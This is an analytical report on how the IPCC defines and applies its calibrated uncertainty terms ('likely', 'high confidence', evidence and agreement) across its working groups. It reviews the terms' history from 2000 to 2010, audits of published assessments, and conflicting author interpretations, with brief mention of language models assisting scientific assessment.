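# Keeping confidence language consistent across domains in AI-assisted scientific assessment

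## What do "likely" and "high confidence" mean in an IPCC report?

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts judge the state of knowledge on a question for decision-makers, such as ministers and city planners. The experts rarely run their own experiments for it and instead weigh the published literature. Because much of that literature is uncertain, they also have to convey how sure they are of their findings. Everyday words do this badly, since readers take "likely" to mean anything from slightly better than even to almost certain. Some assessment bodies have therefore given a small set of words fixed definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has issued such definitions since 2000 and asks its authors to use the same words in physics, ecology and economics.

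Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now help researchers search, summarise and draft text of this kind. They also use words that express doubt or confidence, but no panel has defined those words, and how often a model is right when it uses them varies by subject. This report starts with the IPCC's vocabulary because the IPCC has tried for 25 years to give each term the same meaning across fields.

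### The working groups and the summary for policymakers

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments, which decide what reports it produces. Scientists write the reports in three working groups, over cycles that usually last seven years. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate, Working Group II covers the impacts of climate change and adaptation to them, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which mostly means cutting greenhouse gas emissions.

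According to the IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing paper for a workshop on assessment methods, the Sixth Assessment drew on about 60,000 references. Working Group II alone cited up to 32,000, and each group's report was between 2,000 and 3,000 pages long. Most readers never open these volumes and instead read the summary for policymakers, a short text that a small team of authors drafts from the chapters and governments then approve line by line in a plenary meeting. Afterwards the authors may adjust the long report slightly to match the approved summary, which IPCC insiders call "trickle-back".

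Lead authors, the scientists who write the sections of a chapter, choose the certainty terms. A reader of the summaries will see these terms attached to statements about heatwaves, coastal towns and the cost of solar power, and will naturally compare them. The comparison is valid only if the authors in all three groups meant the same thing by the same term.

### Evidence, confidence, likelihood

The definitions now in use come from the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), which sets out three scales and the order in which a team of authors should use them.

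The team first rates the evidence for a finding as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rates agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good work support the same finding. Agreement means agreement across the scientific community, not just among the people writing the chapter. It also differs from consistency. If ten studies report the same result but share one weak method, the evidence is consistent but poor, and specialists may well not accept the conclusion.

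Confidence is a single judgement about the validity of a finding, based on evidence and agreement. It has five levels: "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". There is no formula for choosing the level. Confidence should rise as evidence and agreement improve, but Mastrandrea and colleagues explicitly allow different levels of confidence for the same combination of the two.

The guidance note rates evidence and agreement on three-step scales, which makes nine combinations, but its rules on when to assign a level of confidence cover only six. If evidence is robust and agreement is high, the team should give a level of confidence or a probability. If only one of those conditions holds, it should do so if possible. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, it should report only those two ratings. The note gives no explicit instruction for the other three combinations, which include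 medium evidence with medium agreement, though several of its authors later advised teams to assign confidence whenever possible.

Mastrandrea and colleagues write that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically", though "high confidence" is easy to misread as an 80 or 90% chance that the finding is true. It also differs from statistical confidence. They ask teams to present findings of "low" and "very low" confidence only for areas of major concern, and to explain why they present them. A chapter with hardly any low-confidence findings may therefore rest on strong science, or its authors may have left the weak findings out.

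Likelihood is the numerical scale. A team can use it once it has a probability from statistics, model runs or a formal survey of experts. The main scale has seven terms. Three others, marked with asterisks below, appeared occasionally in the Fourth Assessment, and authors may still use them where they fit.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
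| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

These ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97% is "extremely likely", "very likely", "likely" and "more likely than not". A team that calls it "likely" is correct by the definitions, but goes against a separate instruction to pick the wording "that conveys the most information to the reader". Someone who knows that instruction may guess that "likely" means between 66 and 90%, but the definition sets no such upper limit. The boundaries are also "fuzzy", so the difference between 65 and 67% should not decide which term a team picks.

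"About as likely as not" means a probability of around one half. A team that does not know the probability must not use the term and should describe the evidence and agreement instead. A team that has a full probability distribution, or a narrow range such as 90 to 95%, should report the numbers rather than use any of the ten terms.

Confidence refers to the knowledge behind a statement, and likelihood refers to the chance of the outcome it describes. Somebody who has examined a fair coin can have very high confidence that heads is about as likely as not. IPCC authors still disagree about how the two scales interact in harder cases. They may give a likelihood without a confidence level only if their confidence is high or very high, so "very likely" on its own implies at least high confidence. For a few findings, they may drop every qualifier because the evidence is overwhelming, as Working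 Group I did in 2007 when it called the warming of the climate system "unequivocal".

### Which scale a finding may use

Mastrandrea and colleagues list six criteria, A to F, for deciding which scale an author team should use, based on how much the team knows about the variable.

| Criterion | What the team knows | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | The variable is ambiguous, or its processes are obscure or beyond measurement | Evidence and agreement, no confidence |
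| B | The sign, with little idea of the magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| C | The order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| D | A range | Likelihood or probability if possible, otherwise confidence |
| E | A probability for an event or a range of outcomes | Likelihood, resting on high or very high confidence |
| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, resting on high or very high confidence |

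A 2007 finding about climate sensitivity is a good example to test against the list because Working Group I knew a lot about one part of the range and much less about another. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming of the Earth's surface after carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Working Group I judged it likely to lie between 2 and 4.5°C, with a best estimate of about 3°C, and very unlikely to be less than 1.5°C. About the top end, it wrote only that values substantially above 4.5°C "cannot be excluded". The criteria came three years after the finding, so this example applies them in hindsight.

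Criterion A does not apply, since the quantity has an exact definition and researchers understand the main processes well enough to model them. The sign (criterion B) is clear, because more carbon dioxide warms the planet. The order of magnitude (C) is also clear, at a few degrees rather than tenths or tens of degrees. If researchers had known only this much, the authors could have written that doubling carbon dioxide causes a few degrees of warming and added a level of confidence. But climate models and the record of past climates also yielded a range (D). Authors who have a range should attach a likelihood if they can, and here they could, so the finding belongs under E. "Likely" puts at least 66% of the probability between 2 and 4.5°C, and "very unlikely" puts at most 10% below 1.5°C. Under the 2010 rules, both statements would presuppose high or very high confidence, which the authors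 need not state.

Criterion F did not apply, because the authors could not put a probability on values above 4.5°C. If at least 66% of the probability lies inside the range, up to 34% lies outside it, and anywhere from almost none to all of that could be at the hot end. The 2007 wording fits both extremes, but the difference matters to anyone planning for the worst. Under the 2010 rules, the authors should treat the top end separately, using criterion D or lower, stating a level of confidence or the ratings for evidence and agreement, and explaining their reasons. They could have explained that models with very high sensitivity matched the observations less well. One variable can therefore fall under two criteria, each covering a different part of its range.

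Many Working Group II findings depend on other findings. For example, a projection of damage to a fishery may depend on a projection of how much the sea will warm. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that teams rate cause and effect separately. A team can then report with high confidence what would follow from an event it considers improbable.

### How the scales changed between 2000 and 2010

The first two IPCC assessments, in the 1990s, had no common vocabulary for uncertainty. In 1990, Working Group I grouped its findings under headings that ran from more to less certain. In the second report, most Working Group II chapters chose to use confidence levels.

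Moss and Schneider wrote the first guidance for all three IPCC working groups in 2000, in time for the Third Assessment. Their scale defined confidence as probability, with "very high" meaning 95% or more, "medium" 33 to 67%, and "very low" 5% or less. They added four terms to describe the state of the evidence, from "speculative" to "well established", and expected later authors to argue with the scheme and revise it. The working groups already differed in how they treated the guidance in the Third Assessment. Working Group II followed it more or less as written, Working Group I devised its own likelihood scale because its certainty came mostly from statistics, and Working Group III used no defined terms.

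The IPCC's 2005 guidance for the Fourth Assessment included both numerical scales and tried to keep them distinct. Likelihood was the probability of an outcome. Confidence was the chance that a model, an analysis or a statement was correct: at least 9 in 10 for "very high", about 8 in 10 for "high", about 5 in 10 for "medium" and less than 1 in 10 for "very low". Two separate ratings, for the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement, covered findings that were hard to quantify.

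"Very high confidence" meant at least 9 in 10 and "very likely" meant more than 90%, so two terms from supposedly different scales had almost the same numerical definition. This made the scales hard to keep distinct, and authors sometimes treated them as interchangeable. One Working Group I chapter even had a "confidence" column that contained terms from both scales.

Each working group also had its own practice. Working Group I mostly used likelihood, writing for example that hot extremes and heavy rain would very likely continue to become more frequent. Working Group II mostly used confidence, with some likelihood terms. It assigned "high confidence" to its finding that coastal adaptation would be harder in developing countries than in rich ones. Working Group III used only levels of agreement and evidence, such as "high agreement, much evidence" for its finding that emissions would keep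 growing under current policies. It reasoned that the sciences it assessed deal with human choices and do not permit numerical estimates of certainty. These differences became a problem when other authors had to merge the three reports into a synthesis. In some places they combined findings from different groups by deleting the certainty terms.

There was a reasonable case for part of this variety. Researchers can estimate a probability from the spread of results in an ensemble of climate models, but not from a set of case studies on farm policy. However, readers could not tell whether a difference in wording reflected the evidence or the group's custom, and the IPCC (2010) acknowledged inconsistent use and "confusion among the readers".

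On 6 and 7 July 2010 the co-chairs of the three groups held a small meeting at Jasper Ridge, a nature reserve at Stanford in California, and decided to rewrite the guidance. The team that wrote the new version, the 2010 note, wanted to finish before Working Group I's authors first met in November. It also had to take account of a review of the IPCC published at the end of August by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies.

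The co-chairs explained the revision in an annex, the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (the Fourth and Fifth Assessment Reports). Since 2010, all three working groups have had to start every key finding from evidence and agreement, even if it ends up as a probability. In 2007, Working Group III had treated evidence and agreement as an alternative to the other scales. The chapter also has to contain a "traceable account", a written explanation of how the team reached its rating. The numbers on the likelihood scale stayed the same, but the instruction to base likelihood ratings on quantitative analysis became firmer.

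The confidence scale no longer has numbers because the co-chairs wanted to stop people from reading a level of confidence as a subjective probability for a poorly defined outcome. The change also made the scale usable in the social sciences, since an author who refuses to put odds on a political decision can still state how good the evidence about it is. This trade-off seems to me only partly defensible, because a word without a number is harder to check.

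### The note in the Sixth and Seventh Assessments

The IPCC did not revise the note for its Sixth Assessment. *Confident, likely, or both* (2020), an analysis of three special reports from that cycle, records that the framework had not changed since 2010, despite complaints that authors had applied it unevenly in the Fifth Assessment and that the boundaries between the three scales were still unclear.

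There is also no sign of a new note to replace the 2010 one for the Seventh Assessment, which is now in progress. In December 2024, 240 experts met in Kuala Lumpur to plan the assessment. The IPCC (2025) lists twelve topics they discussed that cut across the working groups, from finance to tipping points, and uncertainty language is not one of them. The IPCC's February 2026 workshop paper still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements. Neither of the two progress reports from March, the IPCC's *Report by the Working Group I* (2026) and the IPCC's *Report by the Working Group II* (2026), mentions a new note. The IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of Working Group I's first-order draft for 10 August to 2 October 2026, so a new note would now reach those authors after they had written a full draft with the old one.

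The IPCC has added training for its authors. Its *Report by Working Group II* (2025) recounts that teams of working group vice-chairs explained the uncertainty language to each chapter team at the first authors' meeting for a special report on cities, in Osaka in March 2025. The main Working Group II report's authors had a webinar on the same language after their first meeting in December 2025. They probably needed it, because 163 of the 249 people whom Working Group II selected as authors and review editors had never held such a post before.

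Some researchers are working on detailed instructions that would supplement the note without replacing it. In a January 2026 working paper, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, Miersch, Lamb and colleagues examine how to apply the existing framework to evidence about climate policies. Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note, is among them. The IPCC workshop paper similarly suggests borrowing from GRADE, a health research framework for rating the certainty of a body of evidence, to write supplementary guidance for particular kinds of study.

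The tools authors use have changed more than the confidence and likelihood scales. The workshop paper reserves ratings on both scales for human judgement. The cities report's authors may not use AI to write assessment text or draw scientific conclusions, though they may use it for tasks such as searching and translating. Early in 2026, Working Group I was recruiting an "AI Officer" to test tools for reviewing literature, handling review comments and refining text.

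### Two kinds of consistency

People who ask for consistent terms may want consistency of meaning or consistency of assignment. Terms are consistent in meaning when each one stands for the same probability, or the same state of evidence, in every field. They are consistent in assignment when two assessors choose the same term for the same evidence, or when a language model returns the same term each time it assesses the same evidence.

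A term can have a consistent meaning across fields without being assigned consistently within them, and vice versa. Suppose all hydrologists agree on which findings in their field deserve "high confidence", and all economists agree on theirs, but the economists require half as much evidence. Experts in each field then assign the term consistently, but it means different things in the two fields. Now suppose three in four "likely" findings turn out to be true in each field, but any two experts in the same field often disagree about which findings to call "likely". The term then means the same thing on average in both fields, but experts assign it inconsistently.

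The 2010 note standardizes what the terms mean more than how teams choose between them. It gives every team the same definitions, but it allows several levels of confidence for the same combination of evidence and agreement. The likelihood ranges also overlap, so one team can describe a probability of 95% as "likely" and another can describe it as "very likely", and both are correct. Because groups tend to converge on a view and then become too sure of it, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each member write down a rating before the discussion starts. This would also let a team see how much its members' ratings differ.

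A hedge is a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is, such as "probably", "it seems" or "I am fairly certain". The IPCC's terms are also hedges, but they have published definitions. Calibration is how closely stated certainty matches how often the statements prove right. In IPCC documents, however, "calibrated language" means language with agreed definitions, whether or not anyone has compared the statements with what later happened.

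Suppose a team calls 100 predictions "likely", 50 about rainfall and 50 about energy prices, and 70 of them come true. That is within the published range for "likely", 66 to 100%, so the team looks well calibrated. But if 45 of the rainfall predictions and 25 of the energy price predictions came true, the success rate was 90% for rainfall and only 50% for energy prices. A reader who trusted the published definition was badly misled about energy prices.

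Counting hits and misses requires a term defined by a number and an outcome that somebody can observe. "Likely" is defined by a number, but nobody will be able to observe the outcome of a prediction about 2100 for decades. "High confidence" has had no number since 2010, so a count can't show whether one field assigns it more readily than another. Finding that out requires checking the evidence and agreement behind each rating in the chapters.

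## What did audits of IPCC reports find?

Since 2010, several teams have examined how authors used the certainty terms in published IPCC reports. Most counted the terms, which is quick and gives clear numbers. A committee of the InterAcademy Council instead read the conclusions and looked at some of the evidence behind them. This came closer to addressing whether "high confidence" means the same thing in two fields, though the committee discussed only a few examples.

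### The InterAcademy Council's review of the Fourth Assessment

The committee's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), covers the IPCC's procedures as a whole, with a chapter on uncertainty in the Fourth Assessment of 2007. The committee confirmed that the three working groups used the scales in three different ways, and considered part of the difference reasonable. Working Group I writes largely about measurable quantities, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, for which statistics can supply an error range. Working Group III relied mostly on models of economies and energy systems. Of the 26 main conclusions in its summary for policymakers, 22 were qualitative, so a likelihood term would not have suited them.

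A likelihood term would also have been unsuitable for some of the numerical findings. Working Group III estimated that if greenhouse gases were stabilized at 445 to 710 parts per million, the effect on global GDP in 2030 would range from a 3% loss to a small gain. The range came from models with different assumptions about technical progress and how consumers respond to energy prices. Each model contributed its best estimate, so the range did not have a known probability of containing the true cost. The committee therefore thought it wrong to attach a likelihood term to the range without first working out which models deserved more trust.

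The committee's sharpest criticism concerned Working Group II. In 2007 "high confidence" still meant about 8 chances in 10 of being correct, and the IPCC's guidance intended the scale for findings with high agreement and much evidence. Working Group II nevertheless assigned "high confidence" to statements that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries "could be reduced by up to 50% by 2020" and that adapting low-lying, populous coasts to rising seas could cost at least 5 to 10% of GDP. Each statement rested on a small number of unpublished studies. If Working Group II had rated the evidence and agreement instead, readers would have seen how little evidence there was.

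Many of the 71 conclusions about future impacts in the same summary were too vague to test. For example, Working Group II had high confidence that health risks from heatwaves would increase in Central and Eastern Europe, but gave no date, emissions scenario or assumption about how people would adapt. Such a statement could easily have an 80% chance of being true under some set of circumstances. The African statement had thin evidence and was also too vague, since "up to 50%" includes a fall of 2%.

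The committee judged Working Group I more favorably, though it criticized the three terms the group had added to the likelihood scale. The group also switched scales between similar claims. It had "high confidence" that sea-level rise had sped up between the 19th and 20th centuries, and judged that melting ice sheets had "very likely" contributed to the rise since 1993, so it is hard to tell which claim it was surer of.

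The committee recommended that all three Working Groups rate evidence and agreement, explain how they reached their ratings, and give probabilities only for well-defined outcomes. It could not tell from the 2007 reports whose judgements the ratings expressed. Its examples show that a Working Group II team could assign "high confidence" on very little evidence. They do not show how often this happened, or whether it was more common in Working Group II than in Working Group I, because the committee did not sample each group's work and check the evidence in the same way.

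### Which scale each working group prefers

A year later, Rachael Jonassen and Roger Pielke Jr. published an analysis of all 2,744 findings in the three 2007 reports. In *How Many Findings of the IPCC AR4 WG I are Incorrect?*, Pielke (2011) presents the results as support for the committee's criticisms. The two researchers also took a preliminary look at assessments by the US Global Change Research Program and thought the defined terms were applied far less consistently there than in the IPCC reports.

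In 2017, Mach, Mastrandrea and colleagues compared the Fourth and Fifth Assessments in *Unleashing Expert Judgment in Assessment* by counting uncertainty terms in the summaries for policymakers and the chapter executive summaries. Working Group I used likelihood terms more than the other groups in both assessments. The share of confidence terms rose in all three groups, as expected after the 2010 revision. Some chapters still wrote "robust evidence, high agreement" where the note called for a level of confidence. Mach and colleagues attributed such choices to "somewhat arbitrary working-group and disciplinary preferences".

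*Confident, likely, or both* extended this count to the special reports on 1.5°C of warming (2018), on land and on the ocean and frozen regions (both 2019), and added the main text of the chapters. The summaries for policymakers of the Fourth Assessment had contained 4.3 terms per page on average. The land summary contained 11.0 and the ocean summary 10.8. Nearly all the terms now came from one scale: confidence terms made up 79.4% of the total in the 1.5°C summary, 93.6% in the land summary and 98.5% in the ocean summary. Ratings of evidence and agreement, which the InterAcademy Council had wanted in every summary, had almost disappeared, with shares of 0%, 1.5% and 0.5%. (The figures for the 1.5°C summary do not quite add up. The likelihood share is 6.4%, which leaves about 14% of the terms unexplained.)

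Special reports bring together authors from all three working groups, so they allow a rough test of whether authors keep their working group's habits. In the 1.5°C report, chapter 3 had 42% of the report's Working Group I authors and 71% of all the likelihood terms in the chapters. This is consistent with physical scientists bringing their preferred scale with them, but the chapter's subject could also explain the count. Those authors presumably joined chapter 3 because its subject suited them, and research on it may have provided the model results that likelihood terms require. Many authors also can't be classified by earlier working group, because 51% of the land report's lead authors and 61% of the ocean report's had not taken part in the Fourth, Fifth or Sixth Assessment.

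None of these counts compares the three working groups in the Sixth Assessment. *How Robust is the Evidence on Climate Security?* (Scartozzi, 2022) covers only Working Group II and compares its Fifth and Sixth Assessment reports. Scartozzi wrote a program that extracted every sentence with a confidence level and kept those containing words such as "conflict", "violence", "peace" or "security". These statements increased from 81 to 358, but their share of all rated findings hardly changed, from 5.23% to 5.88%, which means that the total number of rated findings grew from about 1,550 to about 6,100. An increase in "high confidence" statements on a topic may therefore reflect little more than an overall increase in ratings.

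Where a sentence had only ratings of evidence and agreement, Scartozzi's program converted them into a level of confidence. High agreement with limited evidence became "medium confidence", and low agreement with medium evidence became "low confidence". The 2010 note has no such formula, so the count includes some confidence levels that no IPCC author assigned. The word "security" also covers food security, which accounts for many of the high-confidence statements. For conflict, violence and peace alone, Scartozzi found 12 statements in the Fifth Assessment and 148 in the Sixth. The number with "high confidence" rose from four to 64, and the number with "very high confidence" rose from zero to five.

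### Cautious or confident?

Two teams used term counts to judge the overall tone of the reports and came to nearly opposite conclusions about the Fifth Assessment.

Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in Working Group I's report. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were between low and medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The highest categories, such as "virtually certain" and "very high confidence", did not exceed 8% in any summary or in the main text of the chapters. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative", given how strongly climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate. They blame the IPCC's guidance, the complexity of the research and political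 pressure.

In *The Evolution of Communicating the Uncertainty of Climate Change to Policymakers*, Molina and Abadal (2021) read the summaries that cover all three working groups, from the Second Assessment to the Fifth, and sorted 837 statements into five levels of certainty.

| Year of report | Statements | High or very high | Medium | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 383 | 33% | 47% | 20% |
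| 2001 | 172 | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| 2007 | 87 | 69% | 23% | 8% |
| 2014 | 195 | 70% | 26% | 4% |

By this count, the Fifth Assessment is not timid. The two teams' results differ partly because they read different documents, and the summary that Molina and Abadal used for 2014 covers impacts and mitigation as well as physics. But the teams also coded the terms differently. Molina and Abadal count "likely" as high certainty, while Herrando-Pérez and colleagues put it in the middle of their scale, and more than half of the likelihood terms in Working Group I's summary were "likely" or "unlikely". The teams also disagree about negative terms, such as Working Group I's judgment that climate sensitivity is very unlikely to be greater than 6°C. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues treat "very unlikely" as equal in certainty to "very likely", which is right, since both leave at most a 10% chance of being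 wrong. Molina and Abadal's scheme for the 2014 report puts "very unlikely" at the lowest level of certainty, with "limited evidence".

The upward trend in the table is also hard to interpret. The 1995 report had no common vocabulary, so Molina and Abadal had to decide for themselves that "is expected to" expressed high certainty and "would probably" medium certainty. The biggest jump came between 2001 and 2007. Molina and Abadal suggest that growth in climate research and clearer criteria for authors both contributed, but their data don't show how much each did. They also suggest that growing certainty helped bring about international agreements. Four reports are weak evidence for that, particularly since the 2009 Copenhagen conference failed to renew the Kyoto Protocol two years after the share of confident statements jumped to 69%.

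### Low-certainty findings and the summaries

In the special reports, low-certainty terms are fairly common in the main text of the chapters but almost absent from the executive summaries and the summary for policymakers. *Confident, likely, or both* documents this in most detail for the ocean report. This is partly because the 2010 note restricts low-confidence findings, and authors said in interviews that they save the limited space for their most robust messages. Scartozzi found few low-confidence statements in either Working Group II report. In Molina and Abadal's data, the share of statements at the low and very low levels fell from 20% in 1995 to 4% in 2014.

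However, this filtering was much weaker, or absent, in Working Group I's Fifth Assessment Report. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues scored each confidence term from 1 to 5 and each likelihood term from 1 to 6, and compared the main text of the chapters with three levels of summary. The averages stayed between 3.1 and 3.5, and the median was always 3. The averages could hide the loss of some uncertain findings, but if most had been removed, the averages would have risen unless many of the most certain findings were removed too. The strength of the filtering may therefore depend on the working group or the period.

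Uneven filtering could mislead anyone who compares fields by reading only the summaries. Suppose two chapters each contain 60 high-confidence and 40 low-confidence findings. If one team sends only high-confidence findings to the summary and the other sends a representative mix, the first team's field will look far more certain.

The findings left out can include some on questions with a fair amount of evidence but little agreement. Scartozzi's conversion rule labels these "low confidence", the same as questions that hardly anyone has studied. Scartozzi regrets that the Working Group II reports contain so few low-confidence findings, and argues that leaving a finding out affects which policies seem possible, just as including it does. IPCC authors also merge findings when they move them from chapters into summaries. They may combine two claims from a chapter, each with its own term, into one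 broader claim with a single new term. The broader claim then has no exact counterpart in the chapter.

Certainty is not the only reason findings are selected for summaries. Some respondents to the InterAcademy Council committee's questionnaire thought that summaries for policymakers gave more weight than the chapters to what was known, sensational or popular with lead authors. The committee also cites a Dutch government agency's finding that Working Group II's 2007 summary focused more on negative impacts than the underlying report did. Governments had agreed to that approach.

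### What a count of terms leaves out

The counts show which scale each group of authors prefers, and that these preferences lasted through several assessments. Different preferences do not prove inconsistency, since different kinds of evidence can justify different scales.

How certain a finding sounds also depends on how precise it is. *ClimateX* (2023), a study of whether language models can judge experts' confidence in climate statements, reproduces Working Group I's latest finding on climate sensitivity. The best estimate is 3°C, the likely range is 2.5 to 4°C, and the very likely range is 2 to 5°C. Working Group I could use the stronger term for the same quantity by widening the range. Frequent use of "likely" in a report may therefore mean that its authors know little, or that they know a lot and are trying to be precise. This weakens Herrando-Pérez and colleagues' case for calling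 the language conservative. The same finding also gives "high confidence" in the 2°C limit, "medium confidence" in the 5°C limit and "high confidence" in the likely range. With "likely" and "very likely", it adds five terms to a count.

Sometimes a likelihood term appears without any new evidence behind it. Working Group II's 2007 summary for policymakers projected increasing risks to coasts with "very high confidence". The technical summary of the same report called these risks "very likely" and kept the "very high confidence". A count would include an additional likelihood statement for the technical summary, even though the evidence about coasts had not changed.

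Chapters can also use the same term after following different procedures. Working Group I's 2007 chapter on the causes of climate change lowered its likelihood ratings to allow for uncertainties missing from the statistical studies, but did not state by how much. Working Group II's chapter on observed impacts used likelihood terms for a similar question and did not mention any such reduction. "Likely" may therefore have stood for stronger statistical results in the first chapter than in the second, a difference that a count of the terms would miss.

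Jonassen and Pielke also used their data to estimate how many findings should turn out wrong. They found 360 findings with a likelihood term in the full text of Working Group I's 2007 report. If the authors were well calibrated, up to a third of the "likely" findings should fail, and smaller shares of the more certain ones. Across all the terms, this came to about 100 findings, or 28%. Pielke calls the result "Nothing too interesting", since it follows from the definitions. The figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because a "likely" finding may have a probability of 90%. Pielke adds that it would be higher if the findings depended on one another. That is true if the authors rated a later finding by assuming an earlier one was correct. If some findings merely tend to fail together, the expected number of failures stays the same, but the actual number is harder to predict.

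### An audit that compares the evidence

To learn whether "high confidence" marks the same strength of evidence in two fields, auditors would have to start from the chapters. They could draw 50 "high confidence" findings at random from each working group and remove the ratings. Assessors who haven't seen the ratings would then read the traceable account and cited studies for each finding, and rate the evidence and agreement themselves. If they judged the evidence robust for 45 of the Working Group I findings but only 20 of the Working Group II findings, the term would have different meanings in the two groups.

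At least two assessors should rate each finding separately, because a gap between fields means little unless it is clearly larger than the disagreement between assessors. The sample should also include findings of low and medium confidence. Otherwise the auditors would miss a strict team that assigns "medium confidence" where other teams would assign "high confidence". Because the 2010 note leaves authors some latitude, it would take a steady shift in one field, rather than a single mismatch, to show inconsistency.

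The assessors' own training is the hardest thing to control. A hydrologist may expect decades of measurements before calling evidence robust, while an anthropologist may accept a few detailed case studies. If experts assess only their own field, the audit will reproduce the difference it was meant to measure. Assessors from both fields should therefore assess some of the same findings from each, so that the auditors can see how far the standards differ.

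For likelihood terms, auditors can also compare findings with outcomes in each field. Jonassen and Pielke recommended that an independent group track the IPCC's findings over time and record their outcomes. Such a group could score only statements that some outcome would contradict. For example, Working Group II wrote that African crop yields "could" fall by "up to" half by 2020, which is compatible with almost any harvest.

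## Why do authors in different fields use the same term differently?

Some of the variation the auditors found reflects differences in the available evidence. But authors with the same evidence can also choose different terms, because the 2010 guidance note allows more than one reading of its scales and teams apply it under pressure.

The most direct evidence of how authors read the note comes from Scott Janzwood's interviews for *Confident, likely, or both*. Janzwood spoke with 12 authors from four chapters of the land and ocean special reports, and with two members of the IPCC Bureau, the panel's elected leadership. Only two of the 14 had contributed to a Working Group I report, so the interviews are weak evidence about the physical scientists who use the likelihood scale most.

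### Two readings of confidence and likelihood

Mastrandrea and colleagues introduce confidence and probability as two ways of communicating "the degree of certainty in key findings", and expect a team to present one or the other in most cases. An author could reasonably conclude that both scales measure how probable a finding is, and that likelihood is the one for cases with numbers. Wüthrich (2016), in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, called this reading "substitutional", since one scale can stand in for the other. But the note by Mastrandrea and colleagues also allows a likelihood only where confidence is high or very high. That rule fits better with the reading Wüthrich called "non-substitutional", in which a likelihood expresses a result and confidence is a judgment about that result.

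Janzwood shows the difference with a sentence from the 2019 ocean report, which states that Arctic sea ice extent "has very likely decreased for all months of the year" since 1979. On the substitutional reading, the authors are at least 90% sure of this and could have written "very high confidence" instead. On the non-substitutional reading, "very likely" means that a particular analysis gave the decrease a probability of at least 90%. The authors still have to decide whether they trust that analysis, and if they think its method was poor, they can have low confidence in the result despite its high probability.

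The choice of reading changes the published term when authors have doubts. Suppose an analysis gives a trend a 95% probability, but the authors suspect that the analysis omits a source of error. Substitutional authors would lower the probability to account for the doubt and write "likely". Non-substitutional authors could keep "very likely" and add "medium confidence". If they also follow the rule that a likelihood term requires high confidence, they would have to write "medium confidence" alone. Readers who saw these three ratings could not tell that the authors agreed about the evidence.

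IPCC authors have done all three. In 2013, Working Group I estimated that greenhouse gases had contributed between 0.5 and 1.3°C of warming since 1951. Dethier (2023) recounts in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* that this range came from two studies whose results implied "very likely", and that the authors lowered the term to "likely" to allow for remaining uncertainties. In the same IPCC report, they wrote that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years, and added "medium confidence", which breaks the rule. The ocean report's glacier team gave its projections only "medium confidence" because the models were relatively simple. One member told Janzwood that the team had not done this consistently and was unsure whether it should.

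Dethier suggests that authors should lower the likelihood if they are fairly sure the missing error would weaken the finding. If they don't know which way the error would push the result, they should leave the likelihood unchanged and express the doubt as a level of confidence. This principle is sensible, but the guidance note doesn't include it.

Most of Janzwood's interviewees leaned towards the non-substitutional reading, but one said that, in practical terms, "very confident" and "very likely" represent similar levels of trust. Most agreed that the distinction was confusing but disagreed about how to fix it. Some wanted both terms in the same sentence, others thought a likelihood already implied high confidence, and one expected the combination to confuse both writers and readers.

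The implied confidence is ambiguous because it could refer to the model behind a number or to the finding as a whole. This distinction hardly matters for an "extremely likely" finding. But "more likely than not" covers everything above 50%, and authors can fully trust the model that produced such a result without thinking the finding is well established.

Specialists have not settled how likelihood differs from confidence either. Harris compares two proposals in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, a 2021 doctoral thesis with the same main title as Wüthrich's paper. Roger Jones, a lead author of three IPCC assessments, takes likelihood to describe the world and confidence to describe how far the authors trust their knowledge of it. The philosopher Eric Winsberg suggests treating confidence as a judgement of how well a probability would survive future evidence. Harris argues that no reading fits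 everything in the guidance. Jones's reading, for example, conflicts with the IPCC's advice to obtain "subjective probabilities" from experts where practical, because those are degrees of belief. In an annex to the note, the IPCC listed a better distinction between its scales as one of the goals of the 2010 revision, but on this evidence the revision did not achieve it.

### From evidence and agreement to confidence

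Authors also differ over how to get from ratings of evidence and agreement to a level of confidence. Most of Janzwood's interviewees treated each pair of ratings as having a proper level of confidence. The guidance note encourages this view with a three-by-three grid of evidence and agreement, which gets darker towards the corner where both are highest and has a confidence scale beside it. But the cells contain no levels of confidence, and Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the relationship between the ratings and confidence as flexible.

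Some conversions seemed obvious to the interviewees, who translated both medium evidence with medium agreement and limited evidence with high agreement as "medium confidence". They found robust evidence with medium agreement harder to convert. Authors can also treat the weakest pair, limited evidence with low agreement, in different ways. An author who scores each scale from one to three and adds the scores gets totals from two to six, which match the five levels of confidence. The pair then becomes "very low confidence". Janzwood suggests "low confidence" instead, and under the guidance note authors should not convert the pair at all.

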